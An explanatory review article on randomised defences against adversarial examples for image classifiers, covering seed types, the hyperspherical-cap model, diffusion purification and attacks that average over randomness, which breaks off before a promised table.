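# Randomised defences against adversarial examples: sensitivity to the random seed and instability under resampling

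## Defences that draw random numbers, and the three seeds involved

An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A randomised defence tries to disrupt such inputs by drawing fresh random numbers at every prediction. For example, it may shift the picture by a few pixels, or add noise and then remove it, before passing the picture to the classifier. The same altered picture can therefore be classified correctly on one submission and wrongly on the next, solely because the random numbers differ. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, describe how to handle this randomness in robustness tests as a long-standing debate. The debate matters in practice because an attacker can often submit the same picture more than once.

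### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could also make a second network trained on different data misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described these changes as small but deliberately worst-case, unlike ordinary noise. The definition has changed little since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still begins with a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy that the network labels as something else.

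The limit on how much an attacker may alter an input has to be stated as a number. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write it as $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $D$ a measure of the distance between them. For images, the usual choices for $D$ are the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common $\ell_\infty$ limit for small images is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't keep to such limits, but defend them because other people can check a claim that includes a number.

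A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and how the defence works, but the defender may still keep one kind of secret. Carlini and colleagues compare it to a cryptographic key. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. Random numbers drawn fresh at each prediction may be kept secret, so long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector, chosen once and added to every output of the network, doesn't qualify because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

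Most white-box attacks follow gradients. The standard one, projected gradient descent, computes how the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

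$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\alpha$ for the step size, $S$ for the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ for the pull back inside it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A robust accuracy of 60% means little without the attack and $\epsilon$ used. For a randomised defence, readers also need to know how results from different draws are counted, because the model may classify the same input correctly on one draw and incorrectly on the next.

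### How three defences use their random numbers

An ordinary classifier is a function $f(x)$, while a randomised defence is a function $f(x; r)$. Here $r$ is all the random numbers used for one prediction, and the system draws a new $r$ each time. A draw is one realisation of $r$ together with the prediction it gives. If $r$ is fixed, $f(x; r)$ is a deterministic classifier.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses random resizing and padding. It puts two extra layers in front of existing classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without retraining the classifiers. The input is 299 pixels square. The first layer picks a whole number $s$ from 299 to 330 and rescales the image to $s$ by $s$ pixels. The second places the result at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. The classifier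 then labels the framed image. An image of side $s$ fits into the frame in $(332 - s)^2$ positions, which is 1,089 for the smallest size and 4 for the largest. The total over all sizes is 12,528 patterns. Here $r$ consists of three whole numbers: the size, the left margin and the top margin.

The defence only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues tested it on 5,000 images that all their undefended networks classified correctly. With the random layers added, accuracy was between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network. Because accuracy varied slightly with the random patterns drawn, they ran each defended model three times and reported the average.

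Randomised smoothing uses noise instead of geometry. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $h$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(h(x + \eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The classifier $g$ returns the label that $h$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ is added to the image. The more probable that label is, the larger the $\ell_2$ distance within which Cohen and colleagues can prove that no alteration changes the answer. $g$ itself is deterministic, because each label's probability is fixed for a given image. But nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a working system estimates the answer by classifying many noisy copies of the image and taking a vote. Randomness enters only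 through this estimate, and $r$ is the noise in all the copies together.

Diffusion purification draws noise at two stages. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to undo noise: for each noise level, it estimates which direction leads back towards realistic images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a filter called DiffPure. Given a possibly adversarial image $x_a$, DiffPure first adds noise in a single jump, up to a chosen time $t^*$ on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (practically nothing but noise):

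$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\; z_0, \qquad z_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$, and the schedule $\beta$ sets how fast the noise builds up. Since $\alpha$ starts at 1 and shrinks, the image fades as the noise grows. The noise is meant to swamp the attacker's small changes while leaving the panda recognisable.

The way back takes many small steps. Nie and colleagues state it as a stochastic differential equation and solve it with a simple numerical scheme, which amounts to repeating the following update with a small step $\Delta$ until $t$ reaches 0:

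$$x(t - \Delta) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[x(t) + 2 s_\theta(x(t), t)\right]\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta}\; z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The term $s_\theta$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction towards more probable images. The last term adds new noise $z$ at every denoising step, so two runs that began from the same noisy image would still produce different images. An ordinary classifier then labels the denoised image.

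On CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour pictures 32 pixels square, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$ for their main $\ell_\infty$ test and a step of 0.001, which gives 100 denoising steps. Including the forward jump, one prediction uses 101 noise images of 3,072 values each, or about 310,000 random numbers, whereas resizing and padding needs three. Liu and Wei group all these numbers into a single "randomness configuration" and treat the purifier as a deterministic function once that configuration is fixed. The configuration corresponds to $r$ in $f(x; r)$.

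$t^*$ must be large enough for the noise to remove the attacker's pattern but small enough to preserve what the picture shows. Raising it from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02%. At $t^* = 0.1$, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for $\epsilon = 8/255$ on 512 test images. That was more than five percentage points above the best earlier defence with the same classifier architecture and no extra training data, but later evaluations put robust accuracy below 47%.

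### Training seed, attack seed, inference seed

Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The phrase "variance across seeds" is common in work on robustness and can refer to quite different things.

The training seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much robustness depends on this seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the seeds 10, 20, ..., 100, and stopped training each one once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within $\epsilon$ alters the label, on the same 100 images for every network.

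The ten networks had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness, the share of images for which the verifier found a proof, varied widely. At $\epsilon = 0.007$ the mean was 54.3% and the standard deviation was 28.9 points. Le and Cao again trained ten networks on a second task, detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, where the standard deviation of certified robustness was at most 11.8 points.

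Ten seeds of one four-layer architecture give only a rough estimate of the effect's size, and 28.9 is the widest spread among the three perturbation sizes that Le and Cao report for MNIST (the others gave 22.3 and 20.5). Images that the verifier could not settle within five minutes also count as unproven, so part of the spread may come from some networks being harder to verify rather than more fragile. Even so, the effect is large enough to matter when comparing methods. Le and Cao looked at eleven papers that claim improvements in certified robustness, and the largest gain in any of them was 9.85 points.

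Once trained, however, each of those networks gives the same label to the same image every time, so none of this is randomness at test time.

The attack seed controls the random choices in the attacker's search. Projected gradient descent commonly starts from a random point, set by the attack seed, within the permitted distance of the original image. Other attacks use the seed even less. The algorithm in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) is deterministic except for optional random restarts. Different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples, so attackers try several and keep the best. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work in which ten or more starts proved effective.

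Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at points far apart, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that the attack seed matters rather little, at least for gradient attacks on deterministic networks of that kind. After an unlucky start, the attacker can run the search again, and an adversarial example that succeeds against a deterministic model keeps working.

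The inference seed determines $r$, the random draw used to classify the input. The defender's system sets this seed at classification time. A white-box attacker knows how the system generates $r$ but not, in general, which value comes next. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the defence also draws values of $r$, perhaps thousands, using the copy's own inference seeds. These seeds do not affect where the attacker's search starts, and there is no reason to expect any of the values to match the one the live system will use. From here on, variability means variability across inference seeds, with the trained model and the altered image held fixed.

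Suppose an attacker submits one adversarial image, with correct label $y$, to the same defence five times. The answers come back right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The image did not change between submissions and neither did the model; only $r$ did. The failure probability $q$ of that image is the share of draws on which the defence gives a wrong answer:

$$q(x) = P_r\left[f(x; r) \neq y\right]$$

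If two of five submissions get wrong answers, the estimate of $q$ is 0.4, but with so few submissions the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.85. For a deterministic classifier, $q$ is either 0 or 1, so a single submission determines it.

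## Why a perturbation found under one seed often fails under another

Each value of $r$ gives a classifier with its own weak points. An attacker working on a private copy searches for the weak points of $f(\cdot\,; r_1)$, but the live system classifies the resulting input with $f(\cdot\,; r_2)$. Liu and Wei therefore treat attacks on randomised defences as transfer attacks, which are built against one model and used on another.

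Transfer attacks often work, as they did between Szegedy and colleagues' two networks, so a new draw doesn't automatically protect a model. Whether a perturbation (the change an attacker adds to an image) still works depends largely on how far it pushed the image past the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes, and on how much that boundary differs under the new draw.

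### The hyperspherical-cap model

Liu and Wei propose a simple geometric picture of the area around a correctly classified image $x_0$. A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the highest-scoring label. They call a direction adversarial if moving along it changes at least one score far more than moving along a random direction would.

The picture depends on two assumptions. The first is that adversarial directions are rare, so a random direction is almost never adversarial. The second is that a path from $x_0$ along an adversarial direction crosses the decision boundary exactly once, at some distance $\gamma$ within the attacker's limit $\epsilon$. Liu and Wei support the first assumption by noting that training a network on images with random Gaussian noise gives it little adversarial robustness.

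Now take any perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$, and let $u$ be an adversarial direction of length 1. Split $\delta$ into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it. Because adversarial directions are rare, the part at right angles hardly affects the scores. Only the part along $u$ counts, and the classifier gets the image wrong exactly when

$$\langle \delta, u \rangle > \gamma$$

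If the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ has the maximum allowed size $\epsilon$, the left side equals $\epsilon \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $u$, and the condition becomes $\cos\varphi > \gamma/\epsilon$. The directions that satisfy it form the hyperspherical cap, a round patch on a sphere, centred on $u$.

If $\gamma$ is half of $\epsilon$, the cap extends 60 degrees from its centre, but a random direction practically never falls inside it. To do so, its cosine with the central direction must be at least 0.5. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between two random directions is typically around $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018.

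Suppose a perturbation is rotated from a random direction towards $u$ at constant length. Under the model, the classifier should be right until the perturbation reaches the rim of the cap and wrong from there on, whichever random direction the rotation started from. Liu and Wei tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an undefended classifier, which had no randomness at test time. For each image, they found an adversarial direction by projected gradient descent (PGD) and drew 100 random directions of the same length. They mixed the adversarial direction into each random one in a proportion $\alpha$ that grew from 0 to 1.

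The classifier is deterministic, so the label must switch abruptly on any single path. If all 100 paths switch at about the same $\alpha$, accuracy averaged over the paths falls steeply. Liu and Wei measured the steepness as the inverse of the distance in $\alpha$ over which accuracy drops from 75% to 25%, and found a mean of 8.9. At that slope, half of the paths switch within about 11% of the full range of $\alpha$. A perfect cap would give an almost vertical drop, so the real boundary is not quite flat, but a path's starting direction made little difference for most images.

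A minority of images gave much shallower curves. These images were already close to the decision boundary, and random perturbations of the same length often fooled the classifier. The rarity assumption fails for them, and their labels may change from draw to draw even without an attacker.

An image can also have several caps, one around each adversarial direction. Liu and Wei allow for this, but in their test they followed only the direction that PGD found for each image. A perturbation that misses one cap may still land in another, so a poor match with one adversarial direction doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

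### Two ways for a perturbation to fail

A two-dimensional example shows how a new random draw can make an attack fail. The image is at the origin, and the attacker can move it by up to 2 units. Under the attacker's draw, the classifier is wrong whenever the horizontal coordinate exceeds 1.

Suppose each draw only shifts the image sideways, by an amount chosen uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. If the attacker stops at 1.01, just past the boundary at 1, a new draw gives a wrong answer only if its shift is greater than −0.01. The failure probability $q$ is therefore $0.31/0.6$, or about 0.52. If the attacker continues to 1.5, the image is still at 1.2 after the worst possible shift, so $q$ is 1. The perturbation at 1.01 was fragile because its margin was small, and moving further past the boundary fixed this.

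Suppose instead that a new draw turns the adversarial direction by 80 degrees. The classifier is now wrong only if the perturbation has a component greater than 1 along the new direction. A perturbation that goes the full 2 units horizontally is well past the old boundary, but its component along the new direction is only $2\cos 80°$, or 0.35. The attacker would have to move 5.8 units horizontally to reach the new boundary, almost three times the limit. The perturbation fails because the function has changed, and no horizontal perturbation within the limit would succeed.

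A compromise between the two adversarial directions can fool both draws. If the attacker moves 2 units at an angle of 40 degrees, halfway between the two directions, the component along each is 1.53, and both draws give a wrong answer. Compromises get harder to find as the number of draws grows. In higher dimensions, $k$ draws could have adversarial directions at right angles to one another. A perturbation shared equally among them has a component of $2/\sqrt{k}$ along each, which exceeds the threshold of 1 only for $k$ up to 3. Attacks that average over the randomness search for such compromises.

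### Small margins

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) started from the idea that networks have small, localised "blind spots", so another small perturbation might move an adversarial image out of them. In a convolutional network, adding Gaussian noise to the input and hidden layers restored the correct label for more than 35% of adversarial examples. Blurring the input restored it for more than 50%, but raised the error on clean images by 3%. Neither treatment reduced the error on adversarial images to the level for clean ones.

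Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used the same fragility to detect adversarial examples. They added noise to an image and checked whether the scores shifted consistently towards a different label. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples that PGD produced, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. They suggested that common attacks overfit to the particular image and conjectured that adversarial perturbations occupy a cone-like region, similar to the later cap model.

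However, this weakness was in the attacks, and other adversarial examples may not share it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the detector as relying on the "common misconception" that the peculiarities of standard attacks can reveal every adversarial example. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) aims to bypass the same detector.

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) tuned two attacks to make the smallest changes that would fool a network, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Disturbing the images slightly before classification restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. Deterministic treatments such as reducing the colour depth worked about as well as random noise, so the recovery didn't depend on randomness. They also found that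 an attacker who makes a larger change can defeat all of these treatments.

The cap model helps to explain why noise fails against deeper perturbations. Gaussian noise spreads over every direction, so noise of the same length as the perturbation typically moves a CIFAR-10 image along $u$ by only about 0.018 of that length. Such noise can move the image back across the boundary only if the image was very close to the boundary. Liu and Wei accordingly conclude that adversarial regions are large and continuous, and hard to leave by adding a little noise.

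But the recovery to 85% is too high for a flat boundary. Noise is as likely to push an image towards the boundary as away from it, so it should return an image just past a flat boundary to the correct side at most half the time. The wrongly classified region around minimal adversarial examples must therefore be narrower than a flat boundary implies, so that most random steps lead out of it. This fits another finding by Dziedzic and Krishnan, that the classifier's output was unusually sensitive to further changes around such examples, with a steeper slope and greater curvature.

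Stronger perturbations can survive noise even when another simple treatment removes them. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports an attack on YOLO, an object detector, that lowered mean confidence from 0.904 to 0.189. Adding Gaussian noise left the mean at 0.187, whereas a slight blur raised it by 0.628.

A small experiment by Xie and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of how margin affects an actual randomised defence. They enlarged 500 ImageNet pictures to 330×330 pixels and padded them to 331×331, which leaves only four possible positions for each picture. The attacker built each perturbation against three positions together, and the defence then used the fourth. The table gives the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, under three attacks.

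| Attack | Accuracy on the three attacked positions | Accuracy on the fourth position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.9% | 97.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.8% | 70.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, limit of 2 brightness levels | 36.4% | 39.6% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and a one-pixel change of position undid nearly all of its successes. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full permitted size, fooled the network on fewer images, but almost all of its successes carried over to the fourth position. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a more elaborate optimisation to find a small perturbation, fell in between.

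The change of position was the same for all three attacks, so the gap between 97.2% and 39.6% must come from the perturbations. Those from the fast gradient sign method probably survived more often because they were deeper, although its single coarse step may also exploit weaknesses that all four positions share. Enlarging the pictures by one pixel, which recomputes the pixel values instead of just moving them, protected the network better. Accuracy at the new size was 97.8% under Carlini–Wagner and 56.2% under the fast gradient sign method. Since even the gradient-sign perturbations became less effective, resizing probably changed the function itself more than moving the pictures did.

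### Changed functions

Randomised defences differ in how much each random draw changes the network's function. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, observed that networks with the same architecture but different initial weights had different vulnerable spots. They used this observation to build a network made of blocks, where each block contains several channels with separately trained weights and a random switch picks one channel per block for every prediction.

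Wang and colleagues compared a switching network with a network that adds Gaussian noise between its layers. Under PGD, 39.9% of attacks failed against the noisy network and 61.0% against a switching network with ten channels in each of two blocks. The gradients varied by similar amounts across draws, with standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.74. In one plotted example, the noisy network's gradients cluster around a single peak, while the switching network's do so less clearly. Draws that all vary around one common function seem to offer less protection than draws that use separately trained weights, even when the gradients have a similar spread.

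Diffusion purification uses the same trained weights in every draw, yet its draws still produce very different functions. Write $p_r$ for the purifier under draw $r$. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker follows is

$$\nabla_x L = J_r(x)^\top \, \nabla L\big(p_r(x)\big)$$

where $J_r(x)$ records how each output pixel of the purifier responds to each input pixel, and $\nabla L(p_r(x))$ is the classifier's own gradient at the purified image. Both factors depend on $r$. A new draw sends the classifier a different image and also changes how a perturbation passes through the purifier.

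Liu and Wei measured the size of this effect on CIFAR-10. The directions in which the purifier moved the image had a mean correlation of 0.22 when they fixed the image and varied the purifier's noise, and 0.93 when they fixed the noise and varied the image within a neighbourhood the size of an attack. The input images in that neighbourhood lay about 1.00 from their centre in $\ell_2$ distance. Purifying them with one fixed noise draw reduced this distance to 0.24, while purifying a single image with many draws produced outputs about 3.28 from their centre.

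They summarise the comparison as a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\, p_r(x)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}_r\left[\mathbb{E}_x\, p_r(x)\right]} \approx 0.006$$

Changing the purifier's random draw contributes about 170 times as much variance to the output as perturbing the input. Distance scales with the square root of variance, so the noise moves the output about 13 times as far as the perturbation does. *Keep It Real* (2025) prints three purified versions of one picture that look clearly different.

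A wide spread of outputs doesn't stop an attack by itself. The classifier still labels about 86% of purified clean images correctly, so much of the spread must leave the label unchanged. Comparing attacks gives more direct evidence. Liu and Wei ran PGD against the purifier on the same images under two different inference seeds. The mean correlation between the two perturbations for an image was 0.08 (standard deviation 0.07). If the perturbation found under the test draw is at the centre of a cap, one with a cosine of 0.08 to it can succeed only if the boundary's distance from the image is at most 8% of the attacker's limit.

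Some of this mismatch may come from the attack's search rather than the defence, since Mądry and colleagues' searches ended far apart even on a single deterministic network. Comparing two searches against the same random draw of the defence would show how much of the mismatch the attack seed explains.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.4% when perturbations made under one random draw were tested under an independent one, but 23.7% when the same draw was used for both. The same-draw attack therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 62 percentage points, and the cross-draw attack by only about 8. Small margins are a less likely explanation for this failure to transfer because PGD keeps raising the loss for all 40 of its steps, whereas DeepFool stops at the boundary. On 200 ImageNet images, the cross-draw attack left accuracy at 66.3%, close to the 68.5% for clean images, but that attack used only an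 approximation of the purifier's gradient.

Attacks made under different draws have more in common than their correlation of 0.08 suggests. Liu and Wei mixed the adversarial direction for the test draw with random directions to make perturbations with any chosen cosine to that direction. At the same cosine and length, perturbations from real attacks under other draws did more damage than these mixtures. Liu and Wei attribute the difference to curvature in the boundary, which the cap model ignores.

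Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, looked for a single perturbation direction that works against every draw of the noise. For 128 CIFAR-10 images, they computed a one-step perturbation against a single known draw and another from the average gradient over 128 known draws. When they scaled both up, the classifier's loss rose sharply for the single-draw perturbation but only moderately for the averaged one, even though the attacker knew all 128 draws. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that no single direction is vulnerable under all noise. However, one gradient step is a weak search, and an attack that recomputes the average gradient at every step could still find a perturbation that works better across draws.

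## Attacks that average over the randomness

A perturbation tuned to one random draw often fails on the next, so an attacker who can't predict the draw needs a perturbation that works on most draws. The standard way to find one is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many fresh draws at every step of the attack. EOT completely broke several early randomised defences, but researchers still disagree about whether it is a fair test of diffusion purification.

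### The objective and its gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, apply EOT in the usual white-box setting. The attacker looks for the perturbation with the highest average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_r\left[L\big(f(x+\delta; r), y\big)\right]$$

The distribution of $r$ doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients. For most defences there are far too many possible values of $r$ to average over all of them. The attacker therefore makes a Monte Carlo estimate, which means averaging over $n$ independent draws:

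$$\hat g_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta; r_i), y\big)$$

In PGD, $\hat g_n$ takes the place of the single gradient, and the attacker makes new draws at each step.

Take the gradient at one pixel, and suppose that it has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across draws. Independent draws have no covariance, so the variance of their sum is $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

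$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_n) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The standard deviation falls only with the square root of $n$, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws. PGD can need many draws because it uses the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which is hard to estimate when the noise is large. If the gradient at a pixel has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 10 and a roughly normal distribution, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 100 draws 84%, and the average of 400 draws 98%.

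Some attackers average the classifier's scores and then compute the loss of the average. This gives the same gradient as averaging the loss itself only if the loss is linear in the scores. The gap between two scores is linear, but cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, is not.

### Breaking random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues tested random resizing and padding against an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns. Inception-v3 still correctly classified 32.8% of the images that it had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on a larger set of patterns "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge.

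Athalye and colleagues showed that the attacker can sample the patterns instead of covering them all. They used EOT with a maximum change of 0.031 per pixel (about 8/255) and targeted a random wrong label for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack produced the target label for every image and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. In their view, the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns.

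They also counted an attack as successful only if the defence got the image wrong in all ten draws. An image with a failure probability $q$ of 0.9 would meet this standard only 35% of the time, so $q$ must have been very close to 1 for nearly every image.

Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of the neurons in each layer. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues first fixed a numerical fault in the defence, which divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode. They then averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and to 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$. Accuracy at the larger $\epsilon$ was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten of ten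 runs.

Guo and colleagues, who proposed several image transformations as defences, also relied on the attacker's lack of access to the test-time randomness, which they called "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these defences to 0% too. Two of the transformations were random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT with an approximate gradient.

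### What averaging can't remove

Even a perfect estimate of the average gradient may be a poor attack direction against the draw that the defence uses next. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when this difference is large enough to stop the attack from changing the prediction. They consider classifiers that average their scores over a set of draws. The attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$ using one set, and the classifier labels the altered image using another.

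Three quantities matter, all measured at the original image $x$ with the test draws. For the correct label $y$ and any wrong label $c$:

- The margin $m_c$ is the score of $y$ minus the score of $c$. It is positive because the classifier gets the original image right.
- The gradient length $G_c = \|\nabla_x m_c\|$ is how fast the margin changes along its steepest direction.
- The angle $\alpha_c$ lies between the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ and $-\nabla_x m_c$, the direction that shrinks the margin fastest.

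If the scores are linear in the image, the margin after the attack is

$$m_c(x + \delta) = m_c - G_c \,\|\delta\| \cos\alpha_c$$

The prediction stays correct exactly when this is positive for every wrong label. For labels with $\cos\alpha_c > 0$, that means

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m_c}{G_c \cos\alpha_c}$$

If $\cos\alpha_c$ is zero or negative, moving along $\delta$ never brings the image closer to label $c$. The ratio $m_c/G_c$ is the shortest distance to the decision boundary, so the condition is the same as the cap model's, with the boundary expressed through scores. For example, with a margin of 2 and a gradient length of 4, the boundary is 0.5 away. A perturbation of length 1.5 then fails if its angle to the best direction is more than about 70.5 degrees.

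Real networks are curved. Let $L$ now stand for a limit on how fast the margin's gradient can change as the image moves. The curvature can then cost the margin at most another $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, and the prediction is safe if

$$\|\delta\|\left(G_c\cos\alpha_c + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|\right) < m_c \quad \text{for every } c \neq y$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a prediction may survive even when the condition fails. Däubener and Fischer tested both versions on 100 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For small perturbations, the share of images that met the linear condition was close to the network's actual accuracy under attack. The curved version was much too strict because the bound they could prove on $L$ was as high as 20, and the share of images meeting it approached zero as the perturbations grew.

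An attacker limited to a given $\epsilon$ can change only the angle, not the margin or the gradient length. Däubener and Fischer found no closed formula for the angle's expected value, but they conjecture that it grows with the variance of the gradient and shrinks with the length of the mean gradient. Simulations with pairs of random 1,000-dimensional vectors were consistent with this.

A simple approximation gives the same pattern. Let $R$ be the gradient's variance across single draws, summed over all pixels, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. If the attacker takes one step using $n$ draws, the classifier averages $k$ draws and the noise is spread over many dimensions, then

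$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + R/n)(1 + R/k)}}$$

For $R = 9$ and a classifier that uses one draw, the cosine is 0.10 with one attack draw, 0.23 with ten and 0.30 with a hundred. More attack draws can't raise it above 0.32, because they don't affect the factor that contains $k$.

The experiments fit this account. Däubener and Fischer attacked several kinds of random network with single gradient steps, using 1 to 100 attack draws and in some cases 1,000. Accuracy fell for every type of network as the number of draws rose, and it also fell under 100-step PGD attacks. The cosines increased at the same time but stayed below 1, even though the networks averaged 100 draws for each prediction.

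An attack can succeed even when the cosine is below 1. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.0% without knowing the next draw, presumably because the boundary was so close that an imperfect direction was enough.

Däubener and Fischer studied the effect of variance by comparing networks with the same architecture but different amounts of randomness. The table shows the results with 100 attack draws and 100 test draws. The perturbation limit differs between the two kinds of data, so only networks within a pair are comparable.

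| Network | Standard deviation of gradient | Length of mean gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Bayesian network | 0.0316 | 0.522 | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, infinite mixture | 0.0959 | 0.504 | 48.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, input noise of variance 0.05 | 1.574 | 49.0 | 35.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, input noise of variance 0.1 | 1.832 | 48.8 | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout of 0.3 | 0.0000 | 0.071 | 42.8% |
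| CIFAR-10, dropout of 0.6 | 0.0000 | 0.060 | 47.0% |

The Bayesian network and the infinite mixture both draw their weights at random, while dropout switches off random units at the stated rate. In each pair, the network with more variable predictions was 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate under attack. Clean accuracy differed by less than one point within each pair, so it can't explain the gaps.

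This is fairly weak evidence that gradient variance itself causes the robustness. There are only three pairs, and in the CIFAR-10 pair the gradient's standard deviation rounds to zero for both networks, so that comparison relies on the variance of the predictions. The more variable network also had a shorter mean gradient in every pair, which alone should make it more robust. The Bayesian network and the infinite mixture were also trained with different objectives, so they differ in more than their variance.

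### Ordinary attacks are often enough

After 2018, many researchers assumed that an attack on a randomised defence needed EOT. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by removing EOT from attacks that had used it.

An attack with $k$ steps and $m$ draws per step computes $k \times m$ gradients. If two attacks take the same number of steps, the one with EOT computes $m$ times as many gradients, and its advantage may come from the extra computation. Gao and colleagues therefore measured an attack's strength by its total number of gradients. They note that white-box attackers don't usually face a limit on gradients, and Athalye and colleagues had argued that slowing an attack down doesn't make a model more robust. Equal computation matters here because the aim was to find out what averaging contributes.

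Their first test used a defence that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. They compared an attack that took ten steps with five random draws per step with one that took fifty steps with one draw per step, so each computed 50 gradients. On 1,000 ImageNet images, both attacks succeeded every time when any wrong label would do, and 99.0% of the time when the attacker had to produce a particular label.

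They then repeated published attacks on five defences with one draw per step, adjusting the number of steps and the step size. The table shows four of these defences. The attacks with and without EOT used equal compute only for the detector by Roth and colleagues. For the other three, the attack without EOT used less.

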